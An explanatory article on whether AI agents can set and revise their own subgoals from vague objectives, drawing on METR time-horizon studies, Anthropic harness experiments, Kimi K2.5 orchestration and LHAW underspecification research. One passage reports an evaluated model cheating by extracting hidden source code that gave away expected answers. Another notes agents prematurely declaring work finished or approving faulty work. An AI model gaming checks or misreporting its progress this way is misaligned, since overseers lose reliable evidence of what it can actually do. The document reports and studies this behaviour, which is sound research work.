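# Whether AI agents can form their own subgoals from open-ended or vague objectives

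## What it means for an AI agent to set its own subgoals

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. On its own, a language model takes in text, produces a response and stops. In an agent, a surrounding program, called the scaffold or sometimes the harness, turns some of the model's text into actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending an email, and feeds each result back to the model as new text. The model uses that result to choose the next action, and the loop continues until the model signals that the work is finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or money. The scaffold also supplies the tools, memory and standing instructions, and in some systems it fixes the order of the work.

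A person starts the loop by giving the agent an objective. Some objectives, such as "rename these forty files by date", specify nearly all of the work, while others, such as "get this website more customers", leave almost everything for the agent to decide. To get the website more customers, the agent has to choose subgoals, which are intermediate results worth having only because they should help achieve the objective. One subgoal might be finding out on which page visitors give up. Decomposition is the process of deriving subgoals from the objective, and a plan is an ordered set of subgoals with some idea of how to reach each one.

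A person can break an objective into subgoals by spelling out the steps in the instructions, the programmer who wrote the scaffold can do it in advance, or the agent can do it itself. In most working systems, all three contribute, and researchers disagree about how well agents do it. What the agent works towards matters more than whether it writes down a plan. An agent that drafts a ten-point plan and then ignores it has set itself fewer subgoals than one that works steadily towards an intermediate result without a written plan.

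### Three kinds of vague objective

People use "vague" for at least three different situations, and an agent needs different abilities in each.

Researchers call an instruction underspecified when it leaves out information but still has a right answer. "Email the contract to Maria" is underspecified when the address book holds three Marias. The person who gave the instruction knows which one is correct, but the agent has to notice that the information is missing and find it, by asking or by looking through earlier correspondence.

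In other cases the goal is fixed but nobody states it. For example, a child who picks up a phone game without instructions has to press things and watch what happens to find out what the designer counts as winning. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of games like this. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on it.

"Make the garden nicer" is vague in a third way. It is open-ended in the strict sense, meaning that many outcomes are acceptable and no fixed test marks completion. A vegetable bed or a pond would do, and the owner may not know which is preferable until one of them is there, so asking questions helps only a little. The agent has to pick one acceptable outcome, work towards it, and judge when it has done enough.

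An agent's performance in one of these situations is weak evidence of how it will do in the others. An agent may sensibly ask which Maria is meant and still do badly with the garden, and a perfect score on hidden-goal games shows skill at finding a target that someone else chose. Real requests often mix all three situations, which is one reason people who have watched the same agent work can form opposite opinions of it.

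### Five skills

In 2025, AI Village, a public experiment with teams of agents, set an objective close to "raise as much money for charity as you can". Success is measured by the money raised, but there is no amount at which the work is finished. Pursuing such an objective well takes at least five skills.

The agent first has to interpret the aim. The instruction does not specify whether pledges count as money raised, or whether the agent should subtract what it spends on advertising. It also omits rules so obvious that few people would think to write them down, such as not lying to donors. An agent that followed the instruction literally could still do something the person would hate.

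Decomposition breaks the aim into pieces. The agent needs a charity, a donation page, a case for giving, a list of people to approach and a record of whom it has already contacted. Some pieces depend on others. For example, the donation page has to work before the agent sends appeals, because otherwise the people it contacts can't use the page to donate.

Direction choice means deciding which of several possible lines of work to pursue. The agent could write to companies that match their employees' donations, organize a sponsored event, or try to get attention on social media. It could competently break any of these into subtasks, so decomposition is not enough to choose between them. The agent also needs to make a reasonable guess, before it has much evidence, about which will raise money, because even a good plan will raise very little if the direction is bad.

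Reprioritization is changing the subgoals as results arrive. Suppose a week of social media posts has brought no gifts, while a single personal email has brought two hundred dollars. A sensible fundraiser would drop the posts and write more emails. An agent can get this wrong by sticking with a subgoal that isn't working, or by switching after every small disappointment, before any approach has had a fair trial.

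Stopping is the least discussed of the five. Since the objective has no end, the agent has to judge when another day's work would bring in too little to be worth it, and say so. It has to make the same judgment about every subgoal. A donation page can always be improved, for example, so the agent has to decide when to stop working on it and get on with raising money.

### Where human direction hides

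Suppose a company announces that its agent raised ten thousand dollars on its own. How strongly this shows the five skills depends on what people had already decided for the agent. They make most of these decisions before the agent starts acting.

| Where direction enters | What people may settle there | In the charity case |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | That the problem is worth the effort and within an agent's reach | Someone picks a cause that is already in the news |
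| Prompt | Subgoals, hints, warnings about dead ends | "Build the donation page first, then write to newsletters" |
| Scaffold | The order of steps, the division of roles, the moments for review | A program makes the agent compare its methods every evening |
| Success measure | What counts as progress, and how soon the agent learns of it | A running total of donations |
| Steering | Corrections after work has begun | A spectator advises the agent to give up on social media |

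The success measure probably matters more than most accounts suggest. If an agent can see a trustworthy score after every attempt, it can keep the changes that raised the score and drop the rest. Reprioritizing becomes nearly mechanical, and deciding when to stop gets easier because the score levels off. Without such a score, the agent has to judge for itself whether its work is going well.

The choice of problem is harder to see because it works through selection. If a team tries its agent on fifty problems and writes up only the one that went well, the agent will seem to readers to have been given exactly the right question. Steering varies greatly in how much it contributes. A person who types "continue" twenty times has contributed less than a person who steps in once with the idea that solves the problem, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of human contribution.

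A result can still be useful when the agent had guidance, since human employees also get a brief, a budget and a manager. But if the agent had a detailed prompt and a live score, the result is mainly evidence that it can carry out a task well, not that it can choose its own direction.

### What METR's time horizons measure

The question interests people outside the field mainly because forecasts about AI depend on it. An agent that can choose and revise its own subgoals could take over whole projects, including AI research. Otherwise, a person would have to break the work down, and that person's time would limit the pace. Much of the argument relies on one chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that researchers and businesspeople share the chart widely, usually suggesting that AI will soon replace a large part of knowledge work.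 The article also cites the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 forecast and called METR's measure the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

The chart plots time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which METR predicts that an agent built on the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. With *t* for the length of the task, *h* for the 50% horizon and *b* for how steeply success falls off, the curve has the form

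*p*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

At *t* = *h*, this gives one half. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*), so if *b* were 1, it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works alone. When agents complete a task, they usually do so faster than people. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance on any one task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

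METR's time-horizon estimates have risen fast, from around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025 to 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 by the end of that year. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the measure's originators, opens with the later figure. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, but acknowledged that even this suite had relatively few tasks too hard for the newest models. In May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

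METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same article gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

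The direction of the trend is more certain than any single number. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's earlier data and carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician William Fithian (2026), used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

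For the five skills, the design of the tasks matters more than the statistics. METR makes the tasks self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that software can check. The clear instructions leave the agent little to interpret. The agent never has to consider whether something else would be a better use of its time, because METR has already chosen the problem, and the explicit criteria largely determine when it should stop.

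METR's time-horizon results do provide some evidence about how agents decompose and reprioritize work by setting their own subgoals, though only within tasks that METR has set. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because the parts of a long task have to be connected. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Completing a task like that requires setting subgoals and revising them.

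Automatic scoring can also encourage agents to cheat. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, it detected more cheating than from any public model it had tested on the same scaffold, and the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The agent set this subgoal itself, and it was effective for the score but did not serve the purpose of the task. This makes it a failure to interpret the aim, possibly a wilful one. METR adds that the prompts in a scaffold can affect how often a model cheats.

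### The sceptical inference

Sceptics accept that the trend is real but deny that it shows agents becoming autonomous in general. Their argument needs three premises, though people often leave out the third.

1. The suites behind the trend consist of bounded tasks, with clear instructions and an automatic test of success.
2. Open-ended work also requires interpreting the aim, choosing a direction and knowing when to stop, and bounded tasks call for little of this.
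3. Progress on bounded tasks does not reliably bring those further skills along with it.

If all three hold, a rising time horizon is not evidence of general autonomy. It does not follow that agents lack these skills, which is a much stronger claim and would require testing the skills directly.

METR itself denies that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate jobs, for three reasons. The comparison is with a newcomer who lacks context, not with an experienced employee. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. And most jobs involve other people and standards that no program can score. METR also reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar,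 and that a software engineer's real job may mean overseeing projects for months or years.

The disagreement is over whether skill at tasks with checkable answers carries over to open-ended ones. One reason to doubt that it does is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that succeed, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review, says the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other domains, though from very different starting levels. This is some evidence that skill carries over, but it doesn't settle the question, because a domain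 can be far from software and still have answers that a program can check.

Figures from inside the companies favour the sceptics. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026), compares METR-based estimates with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. The gap has several possible causes. Agents may choose poor subgoals in real work, or they may choose reasonable ones but lack context that every employee has. Naam's METR figures are also extrapolated from a benchmark index, not measured directly.

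METR's November update tried to test judgment more directly. In one task, models had to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its research, and staff scored the proposals. Models had to interpret the assignment and choose a direction, since many designs would do and no program can recognize a good one. The staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true only if METR's bar is somewhat lower than the standard for work its researchers would use.

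Ten days before that update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they object that most evaluations of whether AI could automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, where progress has been rapid. Their own project, CRUX, gives agents long, messy assignments instead. In its first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents had written.

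That is better evidence that a chasm exists than that it is growing. Showing growth would require repeated measurements of both verifiable and open-ended skill, and these barely exist for open-ended skill. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with better models and scaffolds. METR has only a few judgment tasks, and Matt Putz, one of its researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. On the one task with a reported comparison over time, the models improved within a year. There are too few data points to tell whether open-ended skill is falling further behind verifiable skill or following it with a delay.

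## How a language-model agent turns an aim into a plan

Programs were setting their own subgoals decades before language models existed. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes an early one, the General Problem Solver, which uses means-ends analysis. The program compares the current situation with the goal, picks out a difference between them and looks up an action that reduces differences of that kind. If the action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a subgoal, which the program handles in the same way.

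Suppose a woman wants to get a book to her sister in another city. The book's current location differs from the one she wants, and posting a parcel reduces that kind of difference. The post office takes only wrapped parcels, so wrapping the book becomes a subgoal. Wrapping needs tape and there is none in the house, so buying tape becomes a subgoal of that subgoal. It follows from the original objective, the facts and a table that matches actions to the differences they reduce, even though nobody mentioned tape in the objective.

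But a person has to supply the table. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists what the General Problem Solver needs before it can start: a test for recognizing the goal, terms for describing situations, the possible actions and their conditions, the differences to look for, and the table itself. Writing all this down takes a few lines for the parcel, but it would be most of the job for "get this website more customers".

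### Problems the solver has to finish defining

Simon called a problem well structured to the extent that the solver has everything it needs in advance. The solver needs a definite test of success that a machine can apply. It must be able to represent every relevant situation, move and piece of knowledge, and to predict accurately what its actions will do in the world. All of this must take a practical amount of computing. Other problems are ill structured, and Simon thought most real problems are of this kind. Even chess is ill structured, because the best move exists in principle but no player can compute it.

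Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client gives the size of the family and a budget, and the architect multiplies the budget by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. Nearly every other constraint comes from the architect's memory and reference books. "House" brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, "structure" brings to mind roofing and utilities, and "utilities" brings to mind heating. The architect doesn't recall that the heating has to keep the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside until reaching that part of the design. Simon calls the job "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large", meaning that the architect is solving a fairly definite problem at any given moment, but the job as a whole never becomes one.

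Working this way has drawbacks. The parts of a house affect one another, so a late decision can break a requirement that the architect met months earlier, perhaps without anyone noticing. Some requirements never come to mind. The order of work also affects the result, so an architect who starts with the façade will end up with a different house from one who starts with the rooms.

Simon concluded that AI needed no fundamentally new kind of process for such problems. A program like the General Problem Solver could handle them if it had a large memory that supplied constraints and subgoals as they became relevant. A language model is a good candidate for that memory. Its training text covers thousands of fundraisers, so the word "fundraiser" in a prompt is enough to produce a sensible list of what a fundraiser needs. This memory explains why even weak agents write plausible plans, but it doesn't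 give them a test of success or a way to notice that parts of a plan conflict.

### Planning while acting

In the simplest scaffold, the agent sets subgoals as it works and never writes a full plan. *ReAct* (2022) introduced the pattern most later agents build on, in which the model writes short passages of reasoning between its actions. One passage might name the next subgoal, and another might conclude from an error message that the previous subgoal was a mistake. People showed the model what to do by writing down their thoughts alongside their actions in a few example tasks. The model then chose when to write a reasoning passage.

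An agent can easily revise its plan in this arrangement because it sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Keeping to the plan is harder because the subgoals exist only as sentences in a growing transcript, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that models recall information less accurately as the transcript gets longer.

AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two open-source projects from spring 2023, added explicit planning to the loop. BabyAGI kept a list of tasks and prompted the model to do the top one, add new tasks based on the result and reorder the list. Both projects attracted a lot of attention, but their agents often repeated steps without making progress, added tasks faster than they finished them and accepted their own poor work as done.

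The loop has changed little since then. The models are much better, partly because developers now use reinforcement learning to train them on long tasks with tools. Scaffolds have also improved, and usually keep the plan in a file with a way to test whether each item is finished. An agent can still be very simple. Osmani says in *Long-running Agents* that you can build a working long-running agent in one evening with a short script and a file of tasks.

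### From one sentence to 200 features

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) shows why the file matters. The request was "build a clone of claude.ai", the company's chat website. A project this large doesn't fit into one session, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text, and each new session begins with no memory of the previous one. Even Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with only this request, failed in two ways. It tried to build everything at once and reached that limit halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, it would start a new session, find that a lot was already working, and declare the job done.

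Anthropic's solution was to give the first session a different prompt. In that session, the model sets up a progress log, a script and a file of everything the app should do, and leaves the features for later. The model expanded the single sentence into a list of more than 200 features. One entry is that the "New Chat" button creates a fresh conversation, with five steps for checking this, from opening the main page to finding the conversation in the sidebar. The model initially marked every feature as failing. In each later session, it worked on one feature, then left the code in good order with notes for the next session.

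The list helps with both failures. An agent that takes on one feature per session has a subgoal it can finish, and if 150 features are still marked as failing, it has a clear reason to continue. The model broke the aim into features, but people decided that it should do so, what form the list should take and how fast to work through it. They also chose to copy an existing product, which settles most questions about what the app should do. An aim such as "Build an app that students will love" would have left those questions open.

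In 2026 Anthropic's Prithvi Rajasekaran divided the work of building an app among three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running app looking for faults. Given a one-sentence request for a retro game maker, the planner specified 16 features to be built in ten rounds, including sound effects and an AI level designer, neither of which was in the request. However, the planner's standing instructions were to be ambitious and to look for places to add AI.

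Rajasekaran told the planner to avoid technical detail, because an early mistake would spread to everything built on it. Like Simon's architect, the generator and evaluator defined each part of the problem only when they reached it. Just before each round, they settled the details by agreeing on what would count as done. In one round, they agreed on 27 criteria for the level editor.

Opus 4.5 working alone produced a game maker in which the characters didn't respond to the controls. A team of three agents using the same model produced one that worked, although the character couldn't jump over a wall that blocked the way through the level. According to yx-yan's *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, the single agent cost $9 and took 20 minutes, while the team cost $200 and took six hours. Each setup was run only once, and the budgets were very different, so there is no way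 to tell how much of the improvement came from planning and how much from extra work.

Rajasekaran also tried removing one component at a time, using the newer Opus 4.6. The generator still worked coherently for more than two hours without the division into rounds, so the scaffold no longer needed to divide up the building work. But the agent still did better when the planner made it consider scope first. Without the planner, the generator started building straight away and produced an app with fewer features.

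Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes that scaffolds generally contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date. In a web research example from Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, Opus 4.6's accuracy on a browsing benchmark rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when it could write code to filter the results of its own tools. Besides wasting money, an outdated scaffold can make an agent perform worse, as fixed workflows sometimes do for research agents.

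### Why long plans need checking

Long plans fail because each step adds another chance of error. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the agent catches and repairs 80% of its mistakes, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of success rises to 0.99^20, or about 82%. To do as well on a 200-step plan, the agent would need to catch and repair 98% of its mistakes.

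In practice, mistakes are rarely independent. A wrong assumption at step 2 can spoil every later step, which is why Rajasekaran kept technical detail out of the specification. Many mistakes also don't ruin the whole project. If the search box in the claude.ai clone is broken, the other features still work, and a later session can fix it.

All of this assumes that the agent can recognize a mistake. Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was obviously mediocre. Using a second copy of Claude as the evaluator didn't solve the problem at first. It would find a real fault, then conclude that the fault was unimportant and approve the work. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgments to disagree with and rewrote its instructions. This was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. The evaluator then caught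 faults such as a record button in a music program that recorded nothing. Its evaluations also reflected a good deal of Rajasekaran's own judgment, so the process was less autonomous than it looked.

Checking is valuable before the work as well, when the agent is choosing a direction. Suppose direction A pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, direction B pays 4 for certain, and the agent has time to complete only one. A is worth 3 on average, so the best choice is B, which yields 4. Now suppose that a quick test costing 0.5 would reveal whether A is going to pay. The agent can run the test, pursue A if the result is good and fall back on B if it isn't. The expected yield is

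0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 − 0.5 = 5.3

The test would be worth running as long as it reduced the yield by less than 1.8. But it is only useful if it can reject a worthless A. If it wrongly approves a worthless A with probability *f*, and the agent trusts it, the expected yield falls to 5.3 − 2.8*f*. Once *f* is above about 0.46, the agent would do better to skip the test and choose B. If the test approves everything, the expected yield is only 2.5. An agent that judges its own early results too generously raises *f*.

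In Rajasekaran's web design experiments, the generator had to decide after each evaluation whether to refine its design or try a completely different one. For a museum website, it spent nine rounds on a polished but conventional page, then discarded it and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through. The agent came up with the new direction, but the scaffold had prompted it to consider changing direction after every round.

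### Training a model to delegate

In Anthropic's system, a programmer chose to use a planner and a worker, and other developers have built much larger teams of coding agents on the same principle. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a model to make this decision itself. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model's technical report, describes an orchestrator that can do a task alone or create subagents, give each a subtask and combine their results.

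Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and left the subagents unchanged. If both had been learning at once, it would have been hard to know whether a failure came from a bad division of the work or from a subagent's own mistake. The reward for each attempt has three parts:

*r* = λ₁ *r*(parallel) + λ₂ *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The performance term scores the final result. On its own, it tends to produce an orchestrator that never delegates, so the parallel term rewards creating subagents. The orchestrator can collect that reward by creating subagents with nothing useful to do, so the finish term rewards completed subtasks. During training, the developers gradually reduce the weights on these two added terms, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero, until only the final result counts.

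Moonshot also measured the length of an attempt in a way that favours good decomposition. The length of each stage is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 40, the stage counts as 41 steps. Splitting the longest job in half reduces this to 21, while adding subagents to the short jobs would leave it at 41.

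Moonshot AI did not prompt Kimi K2.5 to work in parallel, but trained it on tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within the step limit. On broad web searches, the trained system was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its F1 score, which penalizes both missing and wrong items, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. The launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, gives a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey from May 2026, reports 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6. Among the industrial systems the survey covers, K2.5 is the only one whose developer has disclosed training the orchestrator this way.

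The training did not make K2.5 a good orchestrator in general. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin et al., 2026) tested ten models on 400 problems that reward dividing up the work, and barred the orchestrator from using tools or solving anything itself. GPT-5.4 came first with an average score of 50.5. K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once but came ninth, with 32.8, although it finished second on two tasks that depend on assigning roles. The unfamiliar scaffold and the subagents, which ran on other companies' models, may have put it at a disadvantage. Even so, the result shows that a model can delegate readily without doing it well.

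Gao and colleagues had a language model grade the orchestrators' work, and it gave them lower scores for combining the subagents' results than for dividing the task or assigning the parts. Simon's architect had the same difficulty with parts that were sound separately but didn't fit together.

A model that can delegate may not do so unprompted. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, O'Connor (2026) removed the fixed loop and let models write the program that controlled their own next steps. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 managed its memory and chained its tools together, but it almost never delegated. O'Connor saw only two attempts, both probably harmful, and telling the agent to delegate didn't help. Yet when the task itself was to run a simple game among copies of the model, such as an auction with sealed bids, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 19 of 24 trials. In a harder version that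 required the copies to run asynchronously, it succeeded in 9 of 24, while the later GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 22. Models are quickly getting better at organizing other agents, but delegating may not have helped GPT-5.4 with ordinary coding.

### When the subgoals are wrong

A planner can also give its workers bad subgoals. In *SCOPE*, Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025) measured how much this hurts performance in TextCraft, a text-only game based on Minecraft in which the player must make items from ingredients in the right order. A language model looked at 50 example games and wrote a program that divides such games into subgoals. The researchers then used these subgoals to train two small neural networks, a manager that proposes the next subgoal and an employee that tries to achieve it. The language model took no part in playing the game.

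| Subgoals given to the employee | Share of games won |
|---|---|
| Based on subgoals written by hand | 0.58 |
| Based on the language model's subgoals | 0.56 |
| None, only the final goal | 0.28 |
| Correct, but in a fixed list with no replanning | 0.24 |
| Based on the language model's subgoals, with 25% of item names wrong | 0.09 |
| Based on the language model's subgoals, with all item names wrong | 0.02 |

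The language model's subgoals were less precise than the handwritten ones. For a wooden trapdoor, it listed one log, then six planks, then the trapdoor, while the handwritten version gave the exact contents of the player's inventory after each step. Performance was only two percentage points lower with the model's subgoals, but it clearly declined when the researchers also removed the quantities.

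Wrong subgoals did far more harm. The researchers created them by swapping some item names for others, so that the manager sent the employee after things it didn't need. With a quarter of the names changed, the agent won about a third as many games as it did with no subgoals. The employee achieved only 29% of its subgoals, and since a game requires several in a row, the chance of failure grew with each one, as it does in a long plan.

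Perhaps more surprisingly, the agent did slightly worse with the fixed list of subgoals than with none, even though every subgoal on the list was correct and achievable. This happened because the employee sometimes failed at a subgoal and nothing adjusted the rest of the plan. A manager that had learned from such failures proposed easier subgoals that the employee could achieve.

These effects may differ in size for language-model agents. The small networks trained on the altered names and had no other knowledge to compare them with. A language model told to collect sand for a wooden trapdoor would have a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

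## Experiments that remove information from the task

Researchers can test how much an agent depends on detailed instructions by removing details from a task it already completes, or making them vaguer, and running it again. The files, tools and test of success stay the same, so if the agent fails more often, the missing information is probably the reason. The new instructions are underspecified, not open-ended, and the researchers know the right answer from the full version.

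In OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took office tasks written by professionals and cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The short prompts no longer explained where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem or exactly how to format the result. Expert graders found GPT-5's work worse with these prompts, and the model struggled most with working out the context. The paper gives the size of the drop only in a chart. The experiment also removed several kinds of information at once, so it doesn't show which omissions made the work worse.

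### How LHAW creates a gap

In *LHAW* (February 2026), Pu, Lee and colleagues at the data company Scale AI removed one or two details at a time from tasks in three existing benchmarks. In MCP-Atlas, agents have to choose among many software tools. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code. The researchers kept tasks that models could already do, at least in part, and sorted the removable information into four kinds.

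| Missing information | What the agent doesn't know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary", with no subject or reader |
| Constraint | Which rules or thresholds to apply | "List top customers", with no measure of "top" |
| Input | Which file, database or system to use | "Use the latest dataset", with no location |
| Context | Background that the requester takes for granted | "Send the report to the team", with no team named |

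In a payroll task from TheAgentCompany, the full instruction directs the agent to a folder of attendance records. There it has to calculate each employee's total earnings from april-attendance-data.csv and a list of salary rates, then save the names and totals as columns in april-payroll.xlsx.

A language model first splits the instruction into pieces and gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task would go if the agent used a wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. The priority for removal is

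criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of the attendance file has a criticality of 1, because the wrong file gives the wrong payroll. Its guessability is 0.5, because the agent could look through the folder, so its priority is 0.5. By the same rules, the name of the output file would get a priority of 1, since the agent can't discover a name that only the requester knows.

The model then rewrites the instruction without the chosen piece. One payroll variant keeps both source files and both column headings but no longer mentions a calculation. The researchers expected a good agent to ask what calculation to perform, although the heading "Total Earnings" is a strong hint.

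It is hard to tell from such a sentence whether the gap matters, so Pu and colleagues ran agents on each variant several times and compared how the attempts ended. They called a gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded but the attempts ended in different states, and benign if the agent reliably filled it in, so that every attempt reached the same successful result. These labels depend on the model as much as on the instructions, so a gap that is divergent for one model might be benign for a stronger one.

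The researchers discarded variants that had become different, complete tasks once information was removed. For example, "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users" without the ages. When every attempt at a variant failed in the same way, a language model judged whether the agents had completed the instruction as now written. If they had, the variant counted as a new task. The final set has 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

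### What questions recovered

On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task in at least one of three attempts when given the full instruction. By the same measure, it solved 60.5% of the variants with one piece of information removed and 38.7% of those with two removed. Pu and colleagues then let the agent question a simulated user, a language model that had the original instruction. The simulated user answered only questions about the removed information and told the agent to use its own judgment on everything else. The success rate rose by 13.2 points with one piece removed and by 41.9 points with two removed.

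Opus 4.5 did better after asking when two pieces were missing (80.6%) than when one was (73.7%). The researchers suggest that the user had more to contribute. Two missing pieces may also be easier to notice than one. The percentages imply 38 variants with one piece missing and 62 with two, so the smaller gain comes from only five variants, and the difference could be due to chance.

These drops in success are a poor measure of how much an ordinary omission lowers performance. The researchers included only tasks that Opus 4.5 could solve, which guaranteed its 100%, and chose the variants so that half were outcome-critical. Opus 4.5 solved 14% of the outcome-critical variants without asking questions and 70% with questions. Averaged over all the models, questions raised success from 44% to 73% on MCP-Atlas, but only from 30% to 37% on TheAgentCompany, where many tasks were too hard even with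 full instructions.

GPT-5.2 asked the most, questioning the user in 97% of its MCP-Atlas runs. A language model reviewer flagged unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs where it asked any. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but Claude asked fewer than half as many questions. Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of its MCP-Atlas runs and never during code repair. Still, asking too often can be better than asking too rarely. In code repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%, the best result of any model.

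How often a model asks questions also depends on how its instructions describe the user. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the instructions described a user sitting beside it, waiting to help. When they described a busy executive, it asked 124, and questions improved its partial progress by 16.7 points instead of 25.6. A scaffold that made GPT-5.2 write a plan first also increased its questions. But with that scaffold it asked in 88% of runs on benign variants and 77% on outcome-critical ones, so planning didn't help it recognize which gaps mattered.

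### Blurred wording

All 285 published variants delete information, but Pu and colleagues also tested two ways of making it less specific. In one spreadsheet task, the agent has to colour the header cells sky blue, and the original instruction includes the exact colour code. After deletion, the agent is told only to change the colour. With vague wording, it is told to use "a specific shade of blue", and with generic wording, "an appropriate color". Across 233 candidate variants from TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% after deletion, 27.5% with generic wording and 19.2% with vague wording.

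The researchers' explanation is that a phrase such as "the file" implies the agent should already know which file is meant, so the agent confidently picks one and continues. A gap left by deleting information is easier to notice. In the spreadsheet task, deletion turned a request to centre the values into an instruction to make sure that all values "are in their cells", which is obviously incomplete.

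That result comes from one model, and *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) found the opposite. It tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks with four scaffolds, in more than 20,000 runs. Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, for goals, context and constraints alike. However, the ambiguous versions often kept useful clues. For a task about counting the lines in a file, the ambiguous version contained a request for a suitable summary, while the version with missing information named the file but contained no request. Ambiguous wording probably does the most harm when it sounds definite but doesn't narrow the choice.

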